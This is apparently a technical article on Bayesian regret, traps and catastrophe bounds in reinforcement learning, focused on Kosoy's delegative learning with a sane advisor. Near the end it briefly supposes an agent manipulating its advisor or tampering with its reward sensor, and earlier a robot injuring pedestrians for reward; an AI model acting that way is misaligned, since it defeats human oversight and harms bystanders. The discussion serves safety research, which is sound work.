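The argument is stronger against treating low Bayesian regret as evidence that an agent will do well in the actual world, because our universe may have a tiny prior probability. Under a prior such as AIXI's, an environment whose shortest program is 100 bits long has weight on the order of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Bayesian regret would have to be below about 10⁻³² to guarantee regret of at most 0.01 in that environment.

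The average is most clearly the right measure when many agents face environments in the proportions given by the prior. Suppose a company puts 10,000 robots in different buildings, and one building in a thousand has a staircase that destroys the robot. The company should expect to lose about ten robots, and the average accounts for that loss. If the company has only one robot and cannot replace it, no other robot's success makes up for its loss. The average may still be a reasonable guide to the decision, but only if there are good reasons for the probabilities in the prior.

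In a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy claims that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have vanishing Bayesian regret for some natural prior. She includes those based on deep neural networks, although she says nobody yet knows how to describe the right prior for them. The claim depends heavily on what counts as "natural", since a contrived prior can make almost any policy look good.

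Her requirement that regret vanish in every environment still leaves some of the dangers in place. The agent that guesses between two doors meets this requirement, yet at every γ it dies half the time in infinitely many environments. Only a bound that covers all environments at the γ in use would rule this out. Whether an agent meets the requirement also depends on what counts as a separate environment. Moving the uncertainty from the prior into a single environment can reduce regret to zero without making the agent any safer, as in the hidden coin example from the first section.

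### When the weights are wrong or arbitrary

*A Bayesian Approach to Learning Bandit Structure in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) notes that Bayesian regret bounds generally assume that the algorithm knows the prior from which the environment is drawn. Suppose the designer in the first example gives the fatal environment a weight of 0.001, but its true frequency is 0.05. The risky policy's Bayesian regret is then 0.0495 instead of 0.00099, and the safe policy's is 0.0095. The designer has chosen the worse policy and cannot detect the mistake by calculating regret with the assumed weights.

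*Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* gives a general bound on the harm from assuming the wrong prior. Bayesian regret under the true prior is at most Bayesian regret under the assumed prior times the largest ratio of true to assumed probability. The ratio here is 50, and the risky policy's regret rises by exactly that factor. If the assumed prior gives zero probability to an environment whose true probability is positive, the ratio is infinite and the inequality gives no limit.

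*Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) proves that a wrong prior changes the expected total reward of posterior sampling by at most about H²ε, ignoring logarithms. Here H is the number of steps and ε is the largest difference between the probabilities that the wrong and correct priors give to any set of environments. An agent with rewards between 0 and 1 per step can lose at most H, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 1/H. For a run of 10,000 steps, the prior's probabilities would have to be accurate to within 0.0001. The bound also compares the agent only with posterior sampling under the correct prior, which may itself be a poor policy when there are traps, as the earlier example with the safe action C showed.

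A longer run doesn't necessarily correct a wrong prior. In an example from *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024), a safe option succeeds half the time, and a risky option is actually equally likely to have a success rate of 3/4 or 1/4. The agent uses posterior sampling but gives the high rate a prior probability of 1/T², where T is the length of the run. If T = 1,000, that is one in a million, and the agent has at most about a one in a thousand chance of ever trying the risky option. It therefore misses a gain of 1/4 per step in half of all cases, so it loses about 0.125 per step on average. Under its own prior, its expected loss is less than a millionth per step.

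The agent in this example could have corrected its beliefs by trying the risky option. *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* (2026) examines how much evidence it takes to overcome a wrong prior. In a bandit where the prior strongly favours the wrong action, the minimum evidence needed to find the right one grows with the logarithm of the prior odds. With two actions, raising the wrong one's prior probability from 0.999 to 0.999999 multiplies the odds by about a thousand but only doubles the logarithm, from about 6.9 to 13.8. This assumes that the agent can keep collecting evidence, but a fatal action ends its learning at the first observation that contradicts the prior.

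### When others bear the loss

*The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* includes drug dosing as one application, where a patient may react very differently than the medical literature describes. A prior based on that literature gives such a reaction little weight. Low average regret over patients may satisfy the dosing system's designer, but the patient with the unusual reaction bears the whole loss and gains nothing from other patients' good results.

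A Bayesian can partly answer this by including harm to other people in the reward. In the first example, the loss from destruction is 99 times the gain from the risky action, so the risk is worthwhile if its probability is below 1 in 100. If harm to others raises the loss to 9,999 times the gain, the threshold falls to 1 in 10,000, and the safe action is Bayes-optimal at the original weight of 0.001.

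Even if the rewards are changed, someone must still decide whose probabilities to use. With the original rewards, an operator who gives the fatal environment a probability of 0.1% prefers the risky action, while a neighbour who gives it 5% prefers the safe one. If the neighbour bears part of the loss, low Bayesian regret under the operator's prior is no reason for the neighbour to accept the risk. Low worst-case regret would be a better reason, because it bounds the Bayesian regret under any prior on the class of environments.

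When people cannot agree on the weights, they can also choose the prior that makes the problem hardest. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* recommends putting more weight on the worst cases if the aim is a strong worst-case bound. In the first example, the hardest prior gives the fatal environment a weight of 0.01. The risky and safe policies then both have a Bayesian regret of 0.0099, which is also the lowest worst-case regret any policy can achieve. In the second example, the hardest prior weights the a-safe and b-safe environments equally, and the lowest regret is γ/2. Even if the operator and the neighbour agreed to use that prior, half of all agents would still destroy themselves.

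## What vanishing Bayesian regret implies about catastrophe probability

Low average regret limits how often an agent destroys itself within its effective horizon, because each catastrophic action lowers the best attainable normalised value by at least Δ and regret includes that loss. The average doesn't show in which environments the agent destroys itself.

### Regret as a sum of losses

Kosoy proves an identity that breaks regret down into the losses from single actions. Write V(s) for the best normalised value attainable from state s, and Q(s, a) for the best value attainable if the agent's next action is a. The difference V(s) − Q(s, a) is the value that the action gives up. It is zero for an optimal action and positive for any other. In every environment μ,

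Reg(π, μ) = Σ γⁿ · E[V(sₙ) − Q(sₙ, aₙ)],

where sₙ and aₙ are the state and action at step n, and the sum runs over all steps from 0 onwards.

The proof uses a telescoping sum. The best value at the start, V(s₀), equals the sum of γⁿ(V(sₙ) − γV(sₙ₊₁)) over all n, because everything except V(s₀) cancels. Subtracting the agent's discounted reward leaves V(sₙ) − [(1−γ)rₙ + γV(sₙ₊₁)] at each step, weighted by γⁿ. Given the state and action, the expected value of the expression in square brackets is Q(sₙ, aₙ). Kosoy states the identity for Markov decision processes, but the same argument works in any environment if the whole history replaces the state.

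The agent from the first section that chose at random on 1% of its steps provides a check. In the a-safe environment, the fatal action lowers the best value from 1 to 1−γ, a loss of γ. The agent takes this action with probability 0.005 at each step in s₁, and it is still in s₁ at step n with probability 0.995ⁿ. At γ = 0.9999, the expected losses, discounted by γⁿ, sum to about 0.98, the same regret as before.

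### From regret to a probability

The identity also bounds the probability of catastrophe. The derivation and its numerical examples are original.

Let τ, which stood for the length of an episode earlier, now be the step at which the agent takes its first catastrophic action. If it never takes one, count γ^τ as zero. No term in Kosoy's sum is negative, and the action at step τ gives up at least Δ, so

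Reg(π, μ) ≥ Δ · E[γ^τ].

An effective horizon of H steps runs from step 0 to step H−1. If the catastrophic action falls within it, γ^τ is at least γ^(H−1), which is never below 1/e, or about 0.37. Therefore

P(τ < H) ≤ e · Reg(π, μ) / Δ.

Averaging both sides over the prior replaces regret with Bayesian regret (BR), so the average probability of a catastrophic action within one horizon is at most e · BR/Δ. For a single environment μ with prior weight ζ(μ), regret is at most BR/ζ(μ), and the bound becomes e · BR/(ζ(μ)Δ).

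If the Bayesian regret is 0.001 and Δ = 1, so that a catastrophe means losing everything, the average probability of catastrophe is at most 0.27%. The bound is 2.7% in an environment with prior probability 0.1, and 27% in one with prior probability 0.01. In an environment with prior probability 0.001, the bound exceeds 100%, so the agent could be certain to destroy itself there.

The limit is inversely proportional to Δ. If an action that loses a tenth of the attainable value counts as catastrophic, the average limit in this example rises to 2.7%. A smaller Δ also makes the definition cover some recoverable mistakes. For Δ = 0.3, the mistake described earlier, which loses 50 steps of reward, is catastrophic at γ = 0.99 but not at γ = 0.9999.

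The probability that the agent's first action is fatal is at most BR/Δ, without the factor e. The a-safe and b-safe pair meets this bound. Under an even prior, the lowest Bayesian regret is γ/2 and the fatal action loses γ, so the bound is one half, which is also the true probability. The factor e matters for later actions, because an agent that acts perfectly until the last step of the horizon and then takes a fatal action with probability p has a regret of only about pΔ/e.

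The factor also disappears if we read γ as the probability that the agent's run continues after each step. Then γ^τ is the probability that the run lasts long enough to include the catastrophic action, so the average probability that such a run contains a catastrophic action is at most BR/Δ, or 0.1% in the example.

### Destruction after the horizon

Over k effective horizons, the factor e becomes e^k. With a Bayesian regret of 0.001 and Δ = 1, the upper bound on the average probability of catastrophe is about 2% over three horizons and 15% over five, and it exceeds 1 over seven. For any fixed number of horizons, the bound still goes to zero as Bayesian regret vanishes, but no Bayesian regret above zero rules out destruction at some later time.

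Suppose an agent earns 1 per step but has a one-in-a-million chance of taking an avoidable fatal action at each step. With 1−γ = 0.0001, its regret is about 0.01. The agent survives for a million steps on average, which is 100 effective horizons, so discounting removes almost all the loss. But the probability that it destroys itself within ten million steps is 99.995%. The table shows the same agent's regret at longer horizons.

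| Effective horizon | Regret | Probability of destruction within one horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0099 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.091 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.91 | 99.995% |

A designer who cares about the first ten million steps should measure regret over a horizon at least that long, because the agent seems nearly perfect over a horizon of 10,000 steps.

Letting γ approach one doesn't remove the problem if the policy changes with γ. Suppose the probability of the fatal action at each step is (1−γ)², or one in 100 million at γ = 0.9999. Regret is then about 1−γ, which vanishes in the limit. The agent's expected lifetime grows much faster than its effective horizon, but for every γ below one, it eventually destroys itself with probability one.

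### Many agents

A risk that is small for one agent can be large for a fleet. If each of 1,000 agents has a 0.27% chance of taking a catastrophic action within one horizon, the expected number of agents that take one is 2.7. This holds whether or not the agents' catastrophic actions are statistically independent, but the probability of at least one catastrophe depends on how they are correlated.

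If each agent faces its own environment, drawn independently from the prior, at least one of the 1,000 takes a catastrophic action with probability 93%. If they all share one environment, the risk may come entirely from a fatal environment with a prior weight of 0.27%. In that case, all of the agents take a catastrophic action with probability 0.27%, and otherwise none do.

Independent dangers are worse if a single catastrophe would harm everyone, while a shared danger is worse if people could cope with losing a few agents but not all of them. A shared danger is also easier to guard against, because an operator can send one agent ahead and stop the rest if it fails. If the dangers are independent, the operator learns little about the other agents from that one's survival.

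The probability of at least one catastrophe among N agents is at most N times the average probability per agent. For a million agents with Δ = 1, using this bound to guarantee a probability below 1% requires a Bayesian regret below about four in a billion. Ignoring constants, that takes an effective horizon H of about 7 × 10¹⁶ steps if normalised regret falls as H^(−1/2), and more than 10³³ steps if it falls as H^(−1/4), the slower rate in Kosoy's main bound.

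### Risks that the optimal policy also takes

Regret measures the expected value an action gives up relative to the optimal policy. If the optimal policy takes the same gamble, the agent incurs no regret by taking it, even when the gamble goes badly.

Suppose an agent in a fully known environment has two actions. The risky action gives a reward of 1 per step but destroys the agent with probability 0.0001 each time. The safe action gives 0.4 per step. At γ = 0.9999, the risky action has a normalised value of about 0.5, so the optimal policy always takes it. An agent that follows this policy has zero regret and a 63% chance of destruction within one effective horizon. At γ = 0.99999, the value of the risky action drops to about 0.09, so the safe action becomes optimal and always taking the risky one has a regret of about 0.31.

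The bound e · BR/Δ limits only actions that are individually catastrophic, so it does not rule out a catastrophic outcome. An action that destroys the agent with probability one in a million lowers the best achievable value by at most a millionth, so it does not count as catastrophic for any sizeable Δ. Many such actions together can still make destruction almost certain.

The bound does extend to outcomes if the agent gains nothing by taking risks. Suppose destruction lowers the best achievable value by Δ, and each risky action has a safe alternative that is otherwise just as good. An action that destroys the agent with probability p then loses pΔ in expectation. Summing these losses using Kosoy's identity gives the earlier inequality, with τ as the step at which the agent destroys itself. When a risk brings extra reward, that reward offsets part of the loss, and the inequality can fail.

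### Severity and harm outside the reward

Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, no catastrophe can add more than 1 to regret. If a broken robot and a destroyed city both reduce the reward to 0 forever, they count equally.

Suppose destruction is 1,000 times as bad as complete failure at the agent's ordinary task. A designer can express this difference by rescaling the rewards so that the agent gets between 0.999 and 1 per step while it operates, depending on how well it does the task, and 0 after destruction. An agent that stays safe but never learns the task then has a regret of at most 0.001. A Bayesian regret of 0.001 would also allow immediate destruction in 0.1% of runs. To guarantee that the agent loses no more than 1% of the value of its task, the designer would now need a Bayesian regret of at most 0.00001.

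Destruction similarly adds little regret when rewards are low. If even the best policy earns only 0.01 per step, an agent that destroys itself immediately has a regret of at most 0.01. When every environment in the prior is like this, an agent can be certain to destroy itself in all of them and still have a Bayesian regret of at most 0.01. No action can lower the best value by more than 0.01, so Δ is at most 0.01 and the bound doesn't usefully limit the probability of catastrophe.

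Harm that the reward function leaves out does not add to regret. Suppose a delivery robot receives reward only for parcels. It earns 1 per step if it drives at full speed through crowded streets and 0.95 if it slows down for pedestrians. Driving at full speed has zero regret however many people the robot injures, while slowing down has a regret of 0.05. A learning algorithm with vanishing regret would have to learn to drive at full speed. Kosoy's theorem does not address this problem, because its hypotheses all share one reward function and differ only in the transitions and the advisor's behaviour.

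### Two agents with the same average

Suppose a steady agent earns 0.99 at every step in every environment, when it could earn 1. A reckless agent earns 1 at every step, except that in 1% of runs it destroys itself at the start and earns nothing. Both have a Bayesian regret of 0.01. With Δ = 1, the upper bound on the probability of catastrophe within one horizon is 2.7% for both agents, but the true probability is 0 for the steady agent and 1% for the reckless one.

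A Bayesian who accepts these rewards has no reason to prefer either agent, but an engineer can find the steady agent's fault more easily. Its shortfall shows in its first run, and the engineer can try to correct it. The reckless agent looks perfect in 99% of runs, so 100 independent test runs have a 37% chance of containing no failure.

Testing is even harder if the 1% comes from the prior. The agent might always destroy itself in one environment, which has prior weight 0.01, and never in the others. Repeated tests in a single safe environment would then never show the agent destroying itself. Bayesian regret does not distinguish this case from one in which the agent has a 1% chance of destroying itself in every environment, because it averages over both the prior and chance events.

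### Heavy tails in bandit problems

Even in a single environment, regret is an average over chance events, and a low average can hide rare runs with enormous losses. Fan and Glynn (2021) show in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* that this is typical of algorithms with the best possible average. They study undiscounted total regret over T rounds of a bandit problem with a fixed environment. They call an algorithm "optimized" if its expected regret grows in proportion to log T with the smallest possible constant. Examples include posterior sampling, for many reward distributions, and KL-UCB, which chooses the arm with the highest plausible mean given the data.

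For such algorithms, under conditions on the reward distributions, the probability that a run's regret exceeds x is roughly 1/x. This holds for x between a small power of T and a fixed fraction of T, and it determines the power of x but not the constant factor. Over 10,000 rounds, regret proportional to the run's length therefore has a probability of very roughly one in 10,000. In a clinical trial, such a run would give most patients the worse treatment.

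Since expected regret is of order log T, Markov's inequality implies that the probability of losing a fixed fraction of the reward is at most of order (log T)/T. Optimized algorithms come close to this maximum. Averages of higher powers of regret also grow quickly. For example, the average squared regret grows roughly at least as fast as T, although the square of the average regret grows only like (log T)².

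The large losses occur when the best arm's first few rewards are poor. The algorithm then judges that arm inferior and rarely tries it again, so the error can last for most of the run. About log T unusually low rewards are enough to cause this, and the probability of that many is an inverse power of T. Overestimating an inferior arm is much less dangerous because the algorithm keeps pulling it, so the error would last only if the arm gave about T unusually high rewards.

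Fan and Glynn prove this by comparing two environments. In the second, the first environment's best arm has a lower mean than its rival, so an optimized algorithm pulls it only about log T times. So few observations give only limited evidence about which environment is real. Runs that are typical in the second environment therefore occur with probability at least an inverse power of T in the first, where they are disastrous.

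The exact power depends on the rewards. For normally distributed rewards it is −1. For rewards of 0 or 1, such as the bird's seeds, the tail is lighter. With release probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, Fan and Glynn's formula gives a power of −(log 0.1 / log 0.5), or about −3.3. Raising the worse lever's probability to 0.85 changes the power to about −1.2, although the bird then loses only 0.05 seeds per wrong press on average. As the two levers become more alike, the power approaches −1.

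*Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) extends the analysis to much broader classes of reward distributions. It shows that the class of all distributions on a bounded range does not satisfy the condition behind the exact 1/x tail, so a power of −1 doesn't follow automatically for rewards between 0 and 1. For rewards with finitely many possible values, it proves an upper bound on the tail that matches the known lower bound.

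Wrong assumptions make the tail heavier. According to Fan and Glynn, if an algorithm assumes normally distributed rewards with half their true variance, the tail's power changes from −1 to −1/2, and expected regret grows roughly like the square root of T instead of log T. Correlated rewards can have a similar effect, even if the algorithm has the right distribution for each single reward. If successive rewards from the same arm have a correlation of 0.5, the power is at least −1/3. Ignoring constants, this means very large losses in about 5% of runs of 10,000 rounds.

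### Lighter tails through more exploration

Fan and Glynn propose exploring more to make very large losses less likely. If KL-UCB explores 1 + b times as much, the tail exponent of its regret becomes −(1 + b) or lower. Doubling the exploration therefore reduces the probability of a very large loss from about 1/T to about 1/T² or less.

Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022) show in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk* that the problem extends beyond optimized algorithms. Any algorithm whose expected regret is of order log T in each environment loses a fixed fraction of the reward with probability at least some inverse power of T. They also construct an algorithm that explores more at the beginning and less near the end. Its worst-case expected regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, and its probability of losing a fixed fraction of the reward shrinks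 exponentially in √T. No algorithm with the same order of worst-case regret can make this probability shrink faster.

A second paper by Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (2023), works out the full trade-off between expected regret and the probability of large losses. It also finds that an algorithm can have a lighter regret tail in a given environment if the length of the run is known in advance. In the discount limit, a policy may similarly depend on γ.

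*Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood* (Gupta, Sethi and Agrawal, 2026) obtains light tails with an algorithm that doesn't know the scale of the rewards. By round t the algorithm must have tried every arm about g(t) times, where g grows faster than log t. It can stay wrong about the best arm only if the averages over all these trials are misleading, and the probability of that falls exponentially in g. Suppose two arms have normally distributed rewards whose means differ by one standard deviation, and g(t) = (log t)². Over T = 10,000 rounds the algorithm tries the worse arm about 85 times, compared with about 18 times for an optimized algorithm. The leading term for the probability of a loss proportional to T is below 10⁻¹⁸, compared with about 10⁻⁴ for the optimized algorithm.

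| Expected regret in each environment | Probability of losing a fixed fraction of the reward | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible, of order log T | About 1/T for normal rewards | Fan and Glynn |
| About 1 + b times the lowest possible | About T^−(1+b) for normal rewards | Fan and Glynn |
| Of order T^β, with β above 0 | Exponentially small in T^β | Simchi-Levi and colleagues |
| Of order g(T), growing faster than log T | Exponentially small in g(T) | Gupta and colleagues |

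The same trade-off appears when actions affect later states. In *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning*, Khodadadian and Moharrami (2025) study algorithms that add a bonus to the estimated value of rarely tried actions, in environments that reset after every episode. The bonus usually depends on the logarithm of the number of episodes. Making it grow with a power of that number instead raises their bound on expected regret but makes very large losses much less likely.

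None of these results covers traps. In a bandit problem, trying a worse arm is never catastrophic in the sense used here, because the best attainable value stays the same after every try. Large losses come from trying the best arm too seldom, so a rule that forces the agent to try every arm makes it safer. In the a-safe and b-safe environments, the same rule would guarantee that the agent takes the fatal action.

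Fan and Glynn show that when bandit algorithms are tuned to minimise average regret, the risk of a bad run can be nearly as high as Markov's inequality permits. This warning about averages does carry over, so without a separate argument about the rare bad runs, a designer has no reason to assume that the probability of catastrophe is much smaller than e · BR/Δ.

### Safe agents with high regret

A low probability of catastrophe doesn't imply low regret. For example, the agent described earlier could run safe tests in s₁ to find out which of two actions was fatal. If it tests forever, it never enters the trap, but it also earns no reward, so its regret is 1 in both environments. An agent that takes the fatal action immediately has regret γ, which is slightly lower, so by this criterion testing forever is slightly worse than entering the trap at once.

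An agent can also be safe but inefficient if it relies on an advisor. Kosoy's theorem assumes an advisor that never destroys long-run value and takes an optimal action with at least some small probability. In a bandit problem every action is safe, so even an advisor that chooses at random satisfies this assumption. Kosoy points out that if an agent always delegates to such an advisor, its normalised regret doesn't vanish unless all actions give the same reward. With the bird's two levers, the agent would average 0.7 seeds per press instead of 0.9, a regret of 0.2 at every discount factor.

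## Making regret vanish despite traps

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning combines posterior sampling with an advisor. The agent acts on its own when it considers an action safe and otherwise lets the advisor take that single action. Its regret then vanishes as γ approaches one, even in environments that contain traps and without resets.

Avoiding unknown traps takes prior knowledge. Kosoy points out that people already have this knowledge for any task they can do themselves, but much of it is intuitive and hard to write down. An advisor can pass it on by acting. Her examples are surgery, rescue work and controlling a spacecraft, where a simulation may leave out important details of the physical world.

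### What the advisor has to do

At each step, the agent either acts or delegates. If it delegates, the advisor chooses an action, which has the same effect as if the agent had chosen it. The agent then sees the advisor's action and the next state.

Kosoy calls an advisor ε-sane if two conditions hold in every state:

1. The advisor never takes an action that destroys long-run value.
2. With probability greater than ε, it takes an action that is optimal for all discount factors close enough to one.

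The second condition is weak. With ε = 0.01, the advisor can choose harmless but poor actions almost 99% of the time. The first condition allows no exceptions, so an advisor with even a one-in-a-billion chance of taking a fatal action fails it.

The agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses. Each describes the environment's transition probabilities and the advisor's behaviour, and under each the advisor is ε-sane. The agent therefore knows that the advisor is ε-sane, but not which actions are safe.

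### The algorithm

The agent divides time into intervals of m steps and proceeds as follows:

1. At the start of an interval, draw a hypothesis from the current beliefs.
2. At each step, look up the action that the optimal policy for this hypothesis recommends.
3. Take the action if every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor a positive probability of taking it in this state. Otherwise delegate.
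4. Update the beliefs by Bayes' rule, using the next state and any action the advisor took.
5. Discard every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η, and rescale the rest.

If the agent discards the hypothesis it drew, then for the rest of the interval it takes any action that passes the test in step 3, and delegates when no action passes. The test works because a sane advisor takes only safe actions, so any action the advisor might take under a hypothesis is safe if that hypothesis is true.

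In the earlier example, the agent could take A or B, one of which was fatal, or the safe action C for a reward of 0.9. Suppose the advisor takes C 90% of the time and otherwise takes whichever of A and B is good. Whichever hypothesis the agent draws, the best action under it is one the advisor would never take under the other, so the agent delegates. After ten delegations on average, the advisor takes A or B, which reveals the true hypothesis. The first nine delegations each lose 0.1 in reward. At γ = 0.9999, the regret is about 0.00009, compared with 0.5 for posterior sampling and 0.1 for the Bayes-optimal policy when neither has an advisor.

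The agent finds the best of several safe actions itself, without delegating. If the bird's advisor presses levers at random, both levers pass the test. The bird then finds the better one by ordinary posterior sampling and ends up earning more than its advisor.

### The regret bound

Kosoy's Theorem 1 applies when γ is high enough for the long-run optimal actions to be optimal under every hypothesis. It states that Bayesian regret is at most a constant C times

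ηN + t̄/m + √((1−γ) · m · ln N / η) + (1−γ) · m · (ln N / η²) · (1/ε + number of actions).

Kosoy doesn't give the value of C. The parameter t̄ is the average of t over the hypotheses, where t is the slope from the first section that limits the loss from a recoverable mistake.

| Term | Source of the loss |
|---|---|
| ηN | The agent discards the true hypothesis |
| t̄/m | The agent ends intervals in states from which it has to recover |
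| The square root | The agent follows the optimal policy for a wrong hypothesis |
| The last term | The agent delegates, and the advisor may choose a poor action |

A lower threshold reduces the first loss and longer intervals reduce the second, but both increase the last two. Kosoy therefore lets η fall in proportion to (1−γ)^(1/4) and m grow in proportion to (1−γ)^(−1/4). All four losses are then of order (1−γ)^(1/4).

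Corollary 1 turns this into a bound for each of the N environments separately, at the cost of another factor of N:

Regret ≤ C · [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + number of actions) · (t̄ + 1)]^(1/4) · (1−γ)^(1/4).

With high probability, the number of delegations over the infinite run is at most of order (1−γ)^(−1/4). If the effective horizon becomes 10,000 times as long, this bound rises tenfold. The agent needs a different threshold and interval length for each γ, so the result applies to a family of policies, one for each γ.

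The bound applies to finite sets of hypotheses. Kosoy's earlier post *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017) shows learnability for countable sets as well, but without the bound's rate. It uses the theorem that a countable class of hypotheses is learnable if all its finite subsets are.

### Why the agent needs few delegations

The proof begins with an imagined version of the problem, in which a signal reveals the true hypothesis whenever the agent is about to discard it. In this version, neither the agent nor the advisor takes an action that destroys long-run value. An interval may still leave the agent in a worse state than the optimal policy would have, but this lowers its later value by at most about 2t(1−γ). One effective horizon contains 1/((1−γ)m) intervals, so these losses add up to at most about 2t/m. This step requires only that the agent's own actions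 preserve long-run value, whereas the same step for posterior sampling without resets required all states to have the same long-run value.

Suppose the agent delegates because the recommended action fails the test. Under the hypothesis it drew, the advisor takes this action with probability above ε. Under at least one other hypothesis, the advisor never takes it. Both hypotheses have a probability of at least η, because the agent has discarded all the less likely ones. The advisor's choice is therefore informative. On average, it reduces the agent's uncertainty, measured by entropy, by at least

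η · ln(1 + ε(1−ε)^(1/ε − 1)),

which is roughly ηε/e for small ε. The same limit holds when no action passes the test, since any choice by the advisor then rules out at least one hypothesis.

The initial entropy is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most ln N divided by this minimum gain. With ten hypotheses, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.01, this bound is about 6,060 over the entire run.

A similar argument covers the steps where the agent acts for itself. Like Russo and Van Roy, Kosoy shows that the agent gains information whenever it loses reward by following the wrong hypothesis. The square of its expected loss in an interval, per step of the interval, is at most the information gained divided by 2η. The total information gained is again at most ln N, which leads to the square-root term.

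The real problem differs from the imagined one only if the agent discards the true hypothesis. Averaged over the prior, this happens with probability at most η(N−1), which accounts for the first term.

### Calculated risks

Kosoy describes discarding unlikely hypotheses as a way for the agent to take "calculated risks". If the threshold is η = (1−γ)^(1/4), an agent with an effective horizon of 100 million steps (1−γ = 10⁻⁸) ignores every hypothesis with a probability below 1%, even if its next action would be fatal under that hypothesis.

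Suppose the agent believes with probability 0.991 that action a is safe and optimal, and with probability 0.009 that it is fatal. It discards the second hypothesis and takes a. The expected loss from this is about 0.009 of the attainable value, while a delegation loses at most about 10⁻⁸ of it. If a is optimal and ε = 0.1, the advisor would probably take it within about ten delegations, which would show that it is safe. An agent that only maximised its expected reward would therefore delegate. Kosoy's agent doesn't, because her proof works only if every remaining hypothesis is likely enough for each delegation to be informative.

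The threshold η also directly limits the probability of catastrophe. In the proof, the agent destroys long-run value only if it has discarded the true hypothesis, so the average probability that it ever destroys long-run value is at most η(N−1). With ten hypotheses and a threshold of 1%, this limit is 9%. It covers the whole run, while the limit derived from regret in the previous section covers only one effective horizon. If η = (1−γ)^(1/4), reducing the limit below 1% for ten hypotheses requires a horizon of about 7 × 10¹¹ steps.

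### How long the horizon has to be

With ten hypotheses, ε = 0.1, four actions, t̄ = 9 and the unknown constant C set to 1, the factor multiplying (1−γ)^(1/4) in Corollary 1 is about 134.

| Effective horizon in steps | Bound on Bayesian regret | Bound on regret in each environment |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 0.13 | 1.3 |
| 10¹² | 0.013 | 0.13 |
| 10¹⁶ | 0.0013 | 0.013 |
| 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | 0.001 | 0.01 |

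Guaranteeing a regret below 0.01 in each environment requires 1−γ to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. An agent taking a billion steps per second would need about a year to complete one horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps. At a horizon of 100 million steps, the bound for a single environment is above 1 and therefore uninformative.

Delegations are very rare at the longest of these horizons. By the corollary, the probability is at most 2% that the agent delegates more than 570 million times, or about once per 56 million steps.

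These figures are upper bounds and don't measure how well the algorithm performs. In the example with actions A, B and C, the same calculation at γ = 0.9999 gives a bound of about 0.5, while the actual regret is about 0.00009. Kosoy's paper contains no experiments, so it is unclear how large the gap would be in more complicated environments.

### Could there be such an advisor?

The theorem assumes an advisor who never makes a fatal mistake. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* concedes that a similar assumption is unrealistic for humans. The assumption also rules out one of the main reasons for building such an agent, which is to prevent catastrophes that people cannot prevent themselves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the work, says in its announcement *New paper* (2019) that Kosoy has a variant in which the agent can mitigate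 catastrophes that its advisor could not handle alone. She left this variant out of the 2019 paper.

An earlier version of the theory, in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, lets the advisor make fatal mistakes if they are extremely unlikely. Only the advisor sees the rewards. The theorem covers an advisor whose probability of taking an action falls exponentially with the value the action gives up. As the horizon H grows, the steepness of this fall must grow faster than H^(2/3), the rate at which losses from the agent's own errors balance losses from the advisor's. For H = 10,000, H^(2/3) is about 464. With that steepness, an action that destroys all value would be about e⁻⁴⁶⁴ times as likely as the best one.

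The advisor must also know which actions are dangerous. Kosoy considers this unavoidable, because the agent cannot learn about a trap from someone who knows no more than it does. If the advisor is uncertain about the environment, the agent's performance approaches that of a Bayes-optimal policy for the advisor's beliefs, provided the agent's prior treats those beliefs as well calibrated. Regret then vanishes only if the advisor's beliefs are confined to a learnable class that contains the true environment.

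Another objection is that an advisor who acts sensibly on its own may not do so after taking over halfway through the agent's plan. Suppose the agent is building a nuclear reactor and the advisor doesn't understand reactors. Kosoy agrees that this is a real problem and suggests that the advisor keep a diary of its reasoning, which would count as part of the environment. An advisor would not start building a reactor without first reading an explanation of how it works. The agent takes only actions that the advisor might take, so it would have to write the explanation first.

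The diary makes the agent's plans easier to inspect, but the advisor still has to judge them. An advisor who accepts a convincing but false explanation may take a fatal action, and the theorem then no longer applies. The 2019 theorem doesn't include a formal analysis of the diary, which Kosoy has said she would like to see.

### Corrupted advice and rewards

The agent's actions may also make the advisor or the reward signal unreliable. For example, the agent might manipulate the advisor, or set its own reward sensor to show 1 forever. If the agent trusted the sensor, tampering with it would look like the optimal policy.

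*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* divides the states into corrupted and uncorrupted ones. The advisor must be sane in uncorrupted states and never move from one to a corrupted state. Corrupted states then work like traps. The agent delegates instead of tampering with the sensor as long as some remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never tamper with it. MIRI adds that the same mechanism protects the agent from harmful changes to itself, which are another kind of trap.

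This protection depends on the advisor recognising corrupting actions in advance. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the advisor must be even more cautious, acting as if the agent would do as badly as possible after any corruption. Kosoy considers this requirement much too strong, because by the time corruption occurs, the agent may know enough to notice it and continue without the advisor. A reader commenting on the post pointed out that its definition of an avoidable event also includes brief harms that always occur, such as a brick hitting the agent in round 2. The definition therefore protects only against corruption that causes a lasting loss.

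### Expanding the set of safe actions

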